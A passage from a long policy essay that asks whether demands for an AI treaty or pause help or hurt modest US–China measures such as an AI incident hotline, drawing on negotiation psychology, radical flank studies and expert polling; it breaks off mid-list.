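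Amanda Hsiao of the consultancy Eurasia Group warns in the National Committee on American Foreign Policy collection that "big, flashy deals" could put the US–China relationship in a more precarious position under the next administration. She recommends gradual progress on less sensitive subjects.

Campaigners' demands for a treaty don't do this harm unless a government ties the hotline to the treaty. Events unrelated to those demands have also done a lot of damage. China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Kimmel's list of the causes of past breakdowns includes that visit, a collision between an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese jet, and NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but no proposal for a treaty.

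### The ratchet

The alternative is to pursue small agreements by themselves, so that each becomes a base for the next. Levin thinks that effective groups in Washington usually work this way. The farm lobby, for instance, quietly makes friends with everybody and keeps receiving more than $10 billion a year in subsidies. His main AI example was the reporting rule in President Biden's 2023 executive order. The rule gave a government office the job of collecting information about frontier models and the legal authority to demand it. Staff would gain experience, people would get used to the government having this information, and later administrations could expand the office instead of having to create one.

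Chinese researchers have suggested similar steps. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, proposes that agencies in both countries first name emergency contacts for AI, then gradually develop these arrangements into more formal crisis mechanisms. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, writing in the National Committee on American Foreign Policy collection, suggests building on the nuclear-AI statement by working with other nuclear states on principles for human control and escalation risks.

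The American record since Levin wrote is mixed. Trump revoked the executive order, which showed that the reporting rule was easy to reverse after all. The Asia Society found that the Geneva channel did not survive the change of administration either, mainly because it relied on generalist diplomats and White House staff instead of an institution with technical skills and authority. The American AI safety institute survived under a new name, and five leading companies now let it evaluate advanced models, but its position is still weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head after four days, and in June administration officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its evaluations.

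This suggests that a small agreement is more likely to last if it creates an institution with its own expertise. A hotline alone would be easier to lose or ignore. During the 2023 spy balloon incident, the Chinese military did not connect the American defence secretary's call on an existing crisis line.

Small steps may also be too slow. Levin acknowledged that people who expect a catastrophe within about three years might reasonably prefer a 2% chance of a policy they think would work. If they expected to have five years, he thought they would be better off with small gains in 2024 and 2026. Another participant, who had long worked in Washington, doubted that the small-gains approach suits Congress today, because Congress now passes fewer and larger laws, often with many minor proposals packed inside them.

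The ratchet alone is not a reason to avoid demanding a treaty. MIRI's staged plan also begins with small measures, and different groups could work on the hotline and the treaty at the same time. Advocates have to choose between them only if demanding a treaty reduces the attention, credibility, trust or time available for the hotline.

### What 13 negotiators and experts think is possible

Kimmel tried to find out which topics the United States and China could still make progress on despite the tension between them. In September 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk published his poll of seven former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people involved in Track II talks on AI safety. They rated twelve possible topics for an official AI dialogue from 1 to 5 on feasibility, meaning the chance that government talks could make meaningful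 progress, and on value, meaning the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable. The former officials, however, gave only two topics a better than 50% chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and the use of new AI models to close security holes in open-source software. The Track II participants were more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent. Four topics led when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

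- the risk that current or near-future AI helps people to build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- biosecurity controls on AI models;
- dangers specific to non-state actors;
- renewed talks on nuclear risk.

Kimmel thinks weapons, biosecurity and non-state actors scored well because experts can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests generally align. The high score for nuclear risk is consistent with the ratchet, since the nuclear-AI statement already existed, but nuclear risk may also have been the easiest subject from the start.

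A sample this small supports very little. If the former officials' feasibility score is an average of seven ratings, one person changing a 2 to a 4 would raise it by almost 0.3 points, enough to move a borderline topic past the halfway mark. Kimmel found all the former officials through his professional contacts, and the Track II group through his contacts and referrals. The former officials may be more pessimistic because they know how such talks go wrong, or because they remember talks that took place before AI looked so dangerous. People who give their time to Track II meetings were probably more hopeful to begin with.

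More importantly, Kimmel asked which topics might succeed, not whether demands for a treaty make them less likely to succeed. His poll helps a negotiator choose an agenda, but it is not evidence that those demands crowd out smaller agreements. Kimmel considers treaties unlikely in the near term and objects to starting with one, but he does not object to having one eventually. He wants a working group to start with undemanding exchanges of information and move on to closer technical and political cooperation, which could become a foundation for "more ambitious arrangements".

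### Talks that aim low on purpose

In an article for the Brookings Institution, MacCarthy and Schonander propose removing bargaining from the AI talks. Technical experts from both governments would meet regularly to compare how they test models before release and how they reduce the risks they find. They would begin with cyberattacks, dangerous weapons, and AI errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Each government would adopt safety measures because it found them useful, never in exchange for concessions. Export controls would stay in separate talks.

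Proponents of this view take the US–China statement on human control of nuclear weapons as their model. Both governments already wanted to keep humans in control for their own reasons, so on this view they only had to negotiate when and where to say so. But the statement still took a long time to negotiate, which suggests that agreements can be delayed even when the two sides don't have to bargain over the substance.

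MacCarthy and Schonander say the talks should not aim at a binding treaty "or even shared norms". They say red lines might come later, after the two sides have built some trust. They also thought the analyst Paul Triolo's proposal for a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines was too ambitious for the next phase. Two months later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an incident channel. But it has no agreed triggers, so it may end up closer to what MacCarthy and Schonander suggested, a promise to get in touch outside the scheduled meetings when something urgent happens.

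Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), makes a similar case for small steps in *Beyond the AI Race* (2026). Xiao argues that calls for sweeping frameworks may be unrealistic while trust is so low, and that the two countries should begin with technical exchanges on safety evaluation, exercises that simulate AI failures, talks on terminology, and ways to communicate about incidents when nobody is sure who caused them. Xiao's list includes two of the modest measures, the incident channel and the terminology agreement.

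But Xiao blames the shortage of trust on the language of an "AI race", not on treaty campaigners. That language, Xiao argues, makes any cooperation look like a concession to the other side. Xiao also cites Cold War arms control agreements, along with hotlines, as useful precedents. The essay is good evidence that a well-placed Chinese researcher prefers to start small, but it does little to show that talk of a treaty prevents anyone from doing so.

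The American think tank R Street opposes binding limits even as a distant goal. Its *AI Dialogue with China*, published the week before the May 2026 summit, advises Washington to talk but sign nothing. It cites two past treaties as warnings. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleship construction, and when Japan withdrew in 1934, the other powers had already planned their navies around the limits. The Soviet Union secretly built a huge biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention banning them. R Street expects AI to be at least as hard to police, because a model's parameter count is a poor guide to its capability and a research programme that breaks the rules looks the same as one that follows them. Scher and colleagues would instead monitor chips and computing power, an approach R Street does not discuss.

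R Street nevertheless supports crisis channels, voluntary norms and efforts to build consensus on military AI, but it worries that friendly talks can drift into binding constraints. It is an example of an organisation that might turn against a hotline once campaigners tie it to a treaty. The ratchet has the same problem, because Kimmel hopes that information sharing will lead to something more ambitious, and R Street would see that as a reason to be careful about sharing information.

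## Does a high opening demand improve the final bargain?

Campaigners who think demanding a treaty will make a hotline easier to get often reason like hagglers, who ask for more than they want and settle for less. Psychologists have studied this tactic for almost 60 years, mostly with students and volunteers bargaining over prices. They find that people who open high tend to get a better deal when they reach one, but are also more likely to reach no deal.

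### The bargaining range

The bargaining range is the set of settlements that both sides prefer to no deal. Suppose a company will pay up to $25 million for a factory, and the owner will accept anything above $17 million. Any price between the two leaves both sides better off than no deal, and the negotiation decides how they share the $8 million difference. If the owner won't accept less than $26 million, there is no range, and a higher opening demand can't create one.

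Negotiations can fail even when both sides could gain from a deal. In *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, Freyberger and Larsen studied offers and counteroffers on eBay. They estimate that, for the median product, 37% of negotiations end without a sale even when the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

Within the range, a first offer can move the price towards it, an effect called anchoring. Adam Galinsky, a psychologist who studies negotiation, attributes this to the offer's effect on attention in *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations* (HBS Working Knowledge). A high list price led estate agents to notice a house's spacious rooms and new roof, while a low figure led mechanics to notice a car's worn belts instead of its low mileage.

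*First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001) reports three experiments in which buyers and sellers negotiated a price. Whichever side made the first offer got a better result, and the first offer strongly predicted the final price. The first mover's advantage was between 1.1 and 1.5 standard deviations (a measure of how much results normally vary), but it fell to between 0.3 and 0.5 when the other side thought about the first mover's alternatives to a deal, the first mover's limit or its own target price. The samples were small, at 38, 32 and 40.

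*The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025), the largest review of the subject, combined 374 results from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. On average, people who made the first offer did better than those who moved second by 0.42 standard deviations, and people who opened ambitiously did better than those who opened moderately by 1.14. Both figures are probably too high, because journals publish positive results more readily than null ones. After correction for this bias, the advantage of moving first ranged from slightly below zero to 0.32, and the advantage of an ambitious opening fell to as little as 0.32. First offers also had less effect in more complicated negotiations.

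### When the other side walks away

A high opening can also end the negotiation. *Starting high and ending with nothing* (Schweinsberg et al., 2012) tested this in two experiments. In the first, run in Britain, some participants received an opening offer of £280 and others one of £140. The higher offer led to clearly more breakdowns, but also to much higher prices when the two sides reached a deal. Extreme offers offended their recipients, and recipients with little power were the most likely to walk away.

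Lee, Loschelder and colleagues found in *Too precise to pursue* that extreme first offers can offend people enough to keep them out of a negotiation. Counting only failed negotiations would miss these people.

In the review by Petrowsky and colleagues, ambitious openings raised the likelihood of breakdown by 0.42 standard deviations and lowered the other side's satisfaction by 0.40. Publication bias does not seem to explain either result, but the figure for breakdowns rests on only 13 results from seven studies, all of negotiations over a single issue. Many earlier researchers left failed negotiations out of their analysis, which made bold openings look better than they were. Max Bazerman of Harvard Business School makes this criticism in an article by Harvard's Program on Negotiation, also called *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*. He adds that people in experiments may be more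 eager to reach a deal than real negotiators are.

To find out why high openings have these effects, Petrowsky and colleagues ran two experiments, each with more than 1,000 Americans. In one, participants played a buyer who could pay at most $25 million for a pharmaceutical plant, and the seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. Buyers who faced higher openings offered more in return. They also thought the talks were more likely to break down and expected a worse relationship with the seller, mainly because the offer made them angry or the seller seemed unpleasant.

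The experiment did not support the idea that a high anchor draws attention to an item's merits. Buyers who heard the higher prices said they thought less about the plant's good points, perhaps because they were annoyed. But they saw the seller as more powerful, which helps to explain their higher counteroffers.

The same trade-off appears when people bargain with their own money. *Understanding the first-offer conundrum* (Schweinsberg et al., 2023) analysed 26 million eBay negotiations. Buyers who opened lower tended to pay less but ran a greater risk of getting nothing, according to the science news service idw. Buyers chose their own offers, so those who opened lower may have differed from the rest in other ways.

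### How much risk is worth taking

To see when the trade-off is worthwhile, suppose the scope of an AI accord can range from just a phone line between the two governments to a long list of shared rules. Suppose also that a modest opening demand has an 80% chance of leading to an accord of scope 10 and a 20% chance of ending in a breakdown of talks. The expected scope is then 0.8 × 10 = 8.

With a bold opening, the accord would have a scope of 14. If p is the new chance of breakdown, the expected scope is 14 × (1 − p), which exceeds 8 only if p is below 1 − 8/14, or about 43%.

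In the review, a bold opening roughly doubled the odds of breakdown on average. A 20% chance of breakdown would become about 35%, but the expected scope would still rise to 9.1, so the bold opening would be worthwhile. However, the review's margin of error puts the risk anywhere from about 23% to 48%, and at 48% the opening would do harm. It would also do harm at 35% if it raised the scope only to 12, because it would then help only if the risk stayed below 33%. The lab figures are at best a rough guide to talks between governments.

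A high opening demand looks worse if the main aim is to have any incident channel at all. In an emergency, the difference between scope 10 and scope 14 may matter much less than whether officials have an agreed line to call. If scope doesn't matter, every rise in the risk of breakdown makes the expected outcome worse. At a 43% risk of breakdown, the high opening gives the same expected scope as the modest one, but the chance of having a channel falls from 80% to 57%.

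Someone who values both having a channel and widening its scope could count the channel as 20 points and each unit of scope as one. A modest opening is then worth 0.8 × 30 = 24 points, and a bold one is worth 34 × (1 − p), where p is the risk that it produces no channel. The bold opening is better only if that risk is below about 29%.

A large demand could also make talks less likely to break down. Campaigners hope it will do so by making a hotline politically safer to support. The demand would then be worthwhile even if it added nothing to the agreement's scope.

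### Asking for too much, then for less

In the door-in-the-face technique, someone makes a large request, is refused, and then makes the smaller request they wanted granted all along. The psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues introduced it in 1975 with three experiments. In the first, they asked students to work as unpaid counsellors to young offenders for two hours a week over at least two years. After the students refused, the researchers asked them to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. About half agreed, compared with about one in six of the students who heard only the zoo request.

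A third group of students heard about both options together and could choose either. About a quarter agreed to the zoo trip, compared with half of the students who had first refused two years of counselling. Both groups could compare the trip with the counselling, so contrast alone can't explain the higher rate. Cialdini and colleagues concluded that when someone gives up a large request for a smaller one, people feel they should make a concession in return.

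In the second experiment, a little over half of the students agreed to the smaller request when the same person made both requests. Only about one in ten agreed when a different person made the smaller request, compared with roughly one in three when students heard only the small request. Each group had only about 20 people, so the drop from one in three to one in ten amounts to about four people. The experiment gives better evidence that the technique stops working when the requester changes than that it backfires.

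Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated the basic experiment on another continent and got similar results (*Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, 2021). People were more likely to agree after refusing an extreme request than when they heard only the target request or heard a similarly small request first. The second comparison suggests that asking twice is not enough by itself to produce the effect. But neither comparison tests what happens when a different person makes the second request.

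People who agree to a small request after refusing a larger one may not follow through. Medical Xpress (2012) describes a review of the research that found this technique good at winning agreement but much less successful at getting people to hand over money. A government could likewise agree to a hotline and then neglect to staff it. The second request also usually follows immediately, while governments may take months to get from a refusal to a smaller proposal.

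### Starting with the small request

Foot-in-the-door is the opposite technique, in which a small request makes people more willing to accept a larger one later. In a 1966 experiment by Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser, some people first answered eight questions about soap. The researchers then asked whether a team could spend two hours in their home listing household products. According to the consultant Yu-kai Chou, about 53% agreed, compared with 22% of people who had not answered the questions.

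One explanation is that people who agree to a small request begin to see themselves as helpful and want to act consistently. In Freedman and Fraser's second experiment, unlike in Cialdini's study, making a small request first still worked when a different person made the larger one. This difference is important because the officials who agree on a hotline may not be the ones who later propose something bigger.

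Chou warns that the overall effect is small, depends on the circumstances, and disappears if people are paid for the first favour. They can then attribute their agreement to the money rather than to the kind of person they are.

The ratchet depends on a similar idea, that a modest agreement makes the next one easier. The experiment gives this idea some support, but it doesn't show that campaigners harm the modest agreement by demanding a treaty at the same time.

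### From haggling to AI diplomacy

In most of these studies, the person who makes the large demand also does the negotiating. With AI, campaigners usually demand the pause and officials negotiate the hotline. Petrowsky and colleagues excluded anchors set by third parties, so their averages don't measure how strongly a campaigner's demand would affect officials. It could still have some effect, because even arbitrary numbers tend to influence people's judgments. For example, an official who has read about MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP might see a limit of 10^26 as generous.

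Other benefits of a high opening are less likely to carry over to campaigners' demands. A high price made the seller of the plant look powerful, but a petition does not do this for the US government. An official who offers a hotline after campaigners have asked for a pause is a different requester and has given nothing up. In Cialdini's second experiment, which is the closest match, a change of requester removed the benefit. A campaigner's demand should cause less offence than an official one, provided the other government believes the campaigner is independent.

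Door-in-the-face could still work inside one country, where the same person can make both requests to the same politician. A campaigner might ask a senator to support a treaty, accept a refusal and immediately ask for a law requiring companies to report AI incidents, which a channel with China would need. But the campaigner would have to set the treaty aside, at least for that meeting, and someone who thinks a treaty is essential may not want to.

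Neither government has demanded a halt and then settled for less. When Scott Bessent proposed the alert system, he had not given up any demand on Beijing, so Chinese officials had no concession to return. Cold War governments sometimes opened with sweeping proposals, such as the American "zero option" on medium-range missiles, so their negotiations match the experiments more closely. Even without a concession, a hotline could still seem more acceptable in contrast to a halt, but contrast alone had little effect in Cialdini's first experiment.

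A ten-year pause and a hotline also have no common scale, whereas a demand for $30 million can pull a buyer towards $22 million because both are prices. Anchoring could still affect details of the hotline that can be measured, such as how quickly a government must report an incident. If one side first demanded notice within an hour, the two might settle on 12 hours instead of 48. The lack of a common scale is less of a problem for door-in-the-face, because counselling and a zoo trip are also different activities, though they serve the same cause.

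First offers matter most where one side's gain is the other's loss. *The remarkable robustness of the first-offer effect* (Gunia and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which the first mover's advantage was 0.60 standard deviations on such issues, but only 0.13 on issues where both sides wanted the same thing. The chip dispute is closer to the first kind of issue, while a hotline is closer to the second, since both governments have agreed to have one.

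An eager first offer can be a mistake even when both sides want the same thing. Petrowsky and colleagues give the example of a job candidate and a recruiter who both want the candidate to work in a particular city. If the candidate asks for it first, the recruiter can pretend to be reluctant and demand something in return. Similarly, a government that shows how badly it wants a hotline gives the other government a chance to demand a concession for it.

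Diplomats are also better prepared than most participants in these studies. They usually arrive with their own targets and have colleagues who study the other side's alternatives, two of the defences that worked for Galinsky and Mussweiler's participants. If a demand is far outside the bargaining range, they may ignore it or decide that no agreement is possible, as ADR Times, a trade site about dispute resolution, warns. Ignoring it would leave a hotline's chances unchanged, but deciding that no agreement is possible could end the talks.

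Finally, governments bargain with each other repeatedly, but 357 of the 374 results in the review came from single encounters. *Winning a battle but losing the war*, by Yossi Maaravi and colleagues (2014), found that negotiators who made extreme first offers did well in individual deals, but the other side became less willing to negotiate with them again. When participants could trade with several others in a market, more of these negotiators' talks broke down and they made less profit overall.

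Governments can also try again if bargaining breaks down. If each attempt has a 20% risk of breakdown, the chance of securing a channel within two attempts is 96%. If the risk is 35%, the chance is 88%. The gap shrinks from 15 percentage points after one attempt to 8 after two, although a failed first attempt still causes delay. These figures assume that a first failure does not make a second more likely, which Maaravi's findings give some reason to doubt.

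Foot-in-the-door fits diplomacy better because governments meet repeatedly and the technique can work even when someone else makes the second request. It would be less likely to work if a government agreed to a hotline only in return for lower tariffs, because its officials could see the hotline as a concession made for a trade deal and feel no commitment to AI safety. Under MacCarthy and Schonander's proposal, each government would adopt safety measures because it finds them useful, which would avoid that problem.

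## Do radical proposals win support for moderate ones?

In social movements, as in the AI debate, one group usually makes the large demand and another makes the small one. The radical flank effect is positive if radicals make a movement's moderates look reasonable, and negative if dislike of the radicals spreads to the moderates.

Most of the research is about protests over civil rights, animals or the climate, and it measures public opinion rather than what officials do. It suggests that radicals often help moderate groups a little, but mainly through radical tactics, such as blocking roads. An AI treaty is a radical aim, but campaigners mostly pursue it with moderate tactics, such as petitions and briefings.

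### Donations to the civil rights movement

The sociologist Herbert Haines concluded in a 1988 book that Black radicals in the American civil rights movement had made white donors more willing to support moderates. He was testing the once common argument that radicals had damaged the movement by provoking a white backlash. He examined the outside income of seven organisations, from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, between 1952 and 1970. According to Morgan's (1990) review of the book, *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, the moderates' income generally rose from 1957, while the two most radical organisations lost income after 1965. Haines also pointed out that Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 during a racial crisis, and that these laws met old demands of the moderate groups.

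Morgan notes that 46% of the income figures were estimated or missing. Haines also included the Black Panthers in his argument, but not in his income data. Donors may have given more simply because civil rights had become the country's most prominent cause.

In *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines judges how radical a group is by how far outsiders accept its objectives, rhetoric and tactics as legitimate. By that definition, a treaty campaign could count as radical for its demand alone. But radical groups usually differ from moderates in both aims and tactics, so we can't tell from the donations which of the two mattered.

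### Radical tactics or radical aims?

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested the effects of radical aims and radical tactics separately in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about one activist group, then about a moderate group from the same movement. The first group had either moderate or radical aims and used either moderate or radical tactics, while the description of the second group stayed the same.

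In an experiment about animal rights with 1,116 participants, the other group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to eating animals. Its members either marched peacefully or blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat trucks and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. In the climate experiment, with 1,656 participants, the other group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either marched peacefully or damaged oil companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars.

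| The other group | Support for the moderate animal rights group (1–7) | Support for the moderate climate group (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate tactics, moderate aims | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate tactics, radical aims | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical tactics, moderate aims | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical tactics, radical aims | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised average support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate experiment. Both increases are small, about 0.14 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person who read about radical tactics would be more supportive than a randomly chosen person who read about moderate tactics only about 54% of the time.

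Simpson and colleagues attribute the increase to contrast. After reading about stone-throwing, people rated the moderate climate group's own tactics as less radical (14.9 instead of 19.1 out of 100). They also identified with the group more, and people who identify with a group tend to support it. But the researchers measured these responses rather than controlling them, so some people may have identified with the group because they already supported it.

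Radical aims had no clear effect on support for the moderate climate group. Its support averaged 71.5 when the other group wanted to end fossil fuel use within a year, and 71.0 when the other group wanted a 15-year phase-out. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public learns more from what activists do than from mission statements, which groups write to present themselves well.

This result is a problem for both campaigners who expect a hotline to look moderate beside a ban and critics who fear that a ban will discredit the hotline. Participants strongly disliked the radical aims. In the animal rights experiment, support for the group with radical aims was 2.53, compared with 4.46 when the same group had moderate aims. That drop was about twice as large as the one caused by radical tactics, yet it did not measurably reduce support for the moderate group.

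The experiments can't rule out a small effect of radical aims, because the radical and moderate aims differed less than the tactics did. In the climate experiment, participants rated the radical tactics 46 points more radical than the moderate ones, but the radical aims only 26 points more radical. If the benefit to moderates grew in proportion to this gap, radical aims would have added about 2 points of support. The measured difference was half a point, with a margin of error of almost 3 points, so an effect of 2 points is still possible.

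The closest match to an AI treaty campaign is a peaceful group with radical aims. In both experiments, the moderate group did slightly better when presented alongside such a group than alongside one that was moderate in every way, but differences this small could easily be due to chance. Participants also read about the two groups in quick succession, which made them more likely to contrast the two.

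### A week of protests on the M25

In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for a week by climbing onto its gantries. Before and after the protests, Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, asked the same 1,415 people about Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues later published the research in Nature Sustainability as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024).

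The share of people who supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, as we would expect if radical groups win support for moderate ones (a positive radical flank effect). But this link accounts for only about 0.02 points of the 0.06-point rise in average support, since awareness rose by 0.21 points on average and each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support.

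The protests also coincided with COP27, a heavily covered United Nations climate conference. Social Change Lab doubts that the conference explains the link, because growing awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with growing support for climate policies. Even so, people who followed the news more closely that fortnight may have heard more about both groups. Asking about the two groups one after the other in the survey may also have sharpened the contrast.

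### Two experiments with newspaper articles

*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect with invented news stories. In one experiment, 485 people in Britain read about campus groups protesting against a university's decision to offer less sustainable food. Some read that a group called PlanetVeg and a second group both protested peacefully. Others read that PlanetVeg protested peacefully while members of the second group harassed people and injured a security guard. A third set read about two violent groups.

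Support for PlanetVeg averaged 3.36 out of 7 when it appeared beside a peaceful group and 4.12 beside a violent one, an increase of 0.50 standard deviations. But in the second experiment, in which 455 people read about a US movement against fracking, the contrast mainly reduced support for the radicals instead of raising it for the moderates. In both experiments, the radical groups differed in their methods, not their demands.

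Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the PlanetVeg experiment with 127 Americans and found almost no effect (0.03 standard deviations). The replication has not been peer reviewed, and its results are consistent with effects from about −0.3 to +0.4. That range excludes an effect as large as the original, but includes the 0.14 that Simpson and colleagues found. Reliably detecting an effect that small would require about 1,600 people.

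### Why some studies find harm

In 2020 Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff published six experiments on how people react to extreme protest. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, extreme tactics made people identify less with a cause, even one they were inclined to agree with. Conservatives became less supportive of an anti-abortion movement after reading that activists had blocked a clinic entrance, and liberals turned against anti-Trump protesters who had caused a traffic jam. The researchers also surveyed 121 activists, who expected extreme protest to increase public support.

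Feinberg and Willer also worked on the 2022 experiments. The two sets of results are compatible because the earlier experiments measured support for the movement whose members had behaved badly, while the later ones measured support for a separate, moderate group. Radical tactics can reduce support for the people who use them and still increase support for moderate groups.

People can dislike disruptive protest without withdrawing support for the cause or its policies. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which disruptive protest alienated people from the activists but did not reduce support for the wider climate movement. In a survey experiment reported by Joly, people disliked obstructive protests, but their support for the activists' goals did not change significantly.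 In the climate experiment by Simpson and colleagues, radical tactics helped the moderate group without reducing support for climate policies.

The M25 survey also found no clear link between awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for policies. The questionnaire, *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions*, asked about stopping new oil exploration, ending new drilling licences and paying for home insulation. These policy results are especially relevant to AI because a campaign might make a moderate think tank more popular without increasing support for the hotline it proposes.

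Results also depend on what people thought beforehand. In the fracking experiment, people who already sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the protesters' tactics. The M25 survey found signs of polarisation. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil tended to go with more support for climate policies among people who already identified with Friends of the Earth, and with less support among sceptics. This pattern was weak when Social Change Lab looked only at changes over the two weeks. Simpson and colleagues, however, found no difference between Republicans and Democrats.

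Contrast also requires people to notice that there are two groups. Simpson and colleagues warn that opponents can weaken or even reverse the benefit by persuading the public that radicals and moderates are one group. News coverage matters too, because many people read about one protest at a time without comparing it with anything. In *Do Words Matter?* (2026), Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma gave 1,907 people in Britain a single report about climate activists, then let them donate money they had just earned to a climate charity. Donations were slightly lower when the report was hostile, but the difference could have been due to chance. When the report was neutral, radical tactics were indirectly associated with lower donations, because readers found them less acceptable and less effective.

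Climate Matters' *Study of the month* describes German coverage of two climate groups. Journalists usually linked the school strikers of Fridays for Future to their demands, but mostly linked the Last Generation, whose members glued themselves to roads, to extremism and crime. The article also summarises a review by Chamberlain and Madsen, who found many cases of radicals helping moderates but thought harm was more likely when the radicals were violent.

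An AI treaty campaign that stays peaceful would avoid much of this danger. But Feinberg and his colleagues count inflammatory rhetoric as extreme, so talk of bombing data centres could still put people off.

### When the small measure weakens the large one

Some treaty supporters have the opposite worry, that a hotline would satisfy people who might otherwise have demanded more. Emily Ho and two colleagues studied a similar problem in six experiments on climate policy. The large measure was a carbon tax, and the small one was a nudge, a minor change in how people are offered a choice. Under the nudge, electricity companies would enrol customers in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out.

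In one experiment, 70% of participants supported the tax when it was the only option, but only 55% did when they could also choose the nudge. In another, which stressed the tax's costs, support fell from 45% to 26%. People seem to have treated the green nudge as a painless substitute for the tax. They were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once, since a nudge to encourage retirement saving did not reduce support for the tax. Graduates of a public policy school responded similarly, with 76% supporting the tax when they considered it first and 59% when they considered the nudge first. More than half of these graduates had held positions influencing policy.

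Carnegie Mellon University reports that the nudge no longer reduced support for the tax when people learned how little the nudge would achieve, or that the tax revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes. Among people who considered the nudge first, support for the tax was 60% without this information and 72–73% with it. Learning how little the nudge would do did not make people less willing to support it.

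The experiments also tested what happens when people consider the large measure first. In one experiment, the carbon tax neither reduced nor increased support for the green nudge, which about 86% of participants supported whether they considered it before the tax, after it or at the same time. But support was already so high that it had little room to rise, and a carbon tax that most people accept is a weak test of whether a radical proposal makes a moderate one look better by contrast.

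If AI policy works in a similar way, campaigners could propose the treaty first without reducing support for a hotline. Supporters of the hotline could protect support for the treaty by saying openly that a hotline would do little to prevent accidents.

### What nobody has tested about AI

No published experiment appears to have tested whether demanding an AI pause, or warning about extinction, changes support for a more modest AI rule. Pollsters usually ask about each policy separately. In the 2023 Rethink Priorities poll on a pause, 70% of Americans wanted AI to be regulated much as the US government regulates food and medicines, and only 25% opposed a pause. Most American voters therefore do not seem to consider a pause extreme, so the contrast with a pause may do little to increase their support for a hotline.

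Researchers could run a fairly simple experiment in which they show half the participants a demand for an AI treaty, then ask everyone whether they support an incident channel with China. They could also vary whether the same organisation proposed both, which the door-in-the-face experiments suggest could matter.

### Dividing the work

Some people in AI safety want different groups to make the large and small demands, with PauseAI pushing for a halt and others for strict regulation. Supporters sometimes cite the British climate movement, in which Extinction Rebellion demanded net-zero emissions by 2025 and a target of 2050 became mainstream. But Extinction Rebellion also used civil disobedience, so this example doesn't isolate the effect of its demand.

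Dividing the work between radical and moderate groups is more likely to succeed if officials can tell the groups apart. That is difficult when one organisation proposes both a ban and smaller measures, as MIRI does by including secure lines between officials in its path to a ban. Opponents would find it harder to link a hotline to a treaty if the proposal came from technical experts who take no position on a treaty. Simpson and colleagues suggest that moderates can also benefit from distancing themselves from radicals, while Climate Matters advises radical and moderate groups to emphasise the concerns they share. Groups can do both by describing the same danger but openly disagreeing about what to do.

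If people compare two proposals only when they see them together, supporters of a hotline should propose it while a treaty is in the news.

Radical tactics may do most of their harm to the treaty campaign itself. In the experiments, moderates gained most clearly from tactics that made the radicals less popular. A campaigner who thinks a treaty is essential has little reason to damage its reputation for a slightly better chance of a hotline, especially when the evidence is only about public opinion. Peaceful campaigning avoids that harm, but it may help the hotline less.

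Having separate groups does not create more official time, so a treaty could still crowd out the hotline, however moderate the hotline looks.

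## Does Beijing read pause and treaty proposals as containment?

A hotline also needs the cooperation of officials in Beijing, who may react to demands for a halt quite differently from the British and American public. Critics of treaty campaigns fear that if a Western group proposes halting frontier AI, Chinese officials or scholars will see this as a way to preserve an American lead. The critics fear that these officials and scholars will then grow wary of smaller offers too, because those also come from foreigners who talk about AI safety.

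The campaign harms the hotline in this way only if every step happens. Chinese officials might distrust a halt and still judge a hotline on its merits. They might also distrust every American AI proposal because of export controls, in which case the demand for a halt would make little difference.

The weight of a Chinese statement also depends on who makes it. The Foreign Ministry speaks for the state. The Communist Party owns People's Daily, which owns Global Times, and the state owns China Daily. Their editorials show which views the authorities are happy to see in print, but not what Chinese negotiators would accept. Scholars may advise officials, but they can't commit the government.

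### What reaches Chinese readers

Western warnings about AI do reach China. In AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), a fellow at GovAI analysed 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four Western essays:

- *Situational Awareness*, which argues for preserving American dominance through an AI version of the Manhattan Project;
- *Superintelligence Strategy*, which argues that states may deter each other from building superintelligence;
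- *AI 2027*, a scenario of a race between the United States and China;
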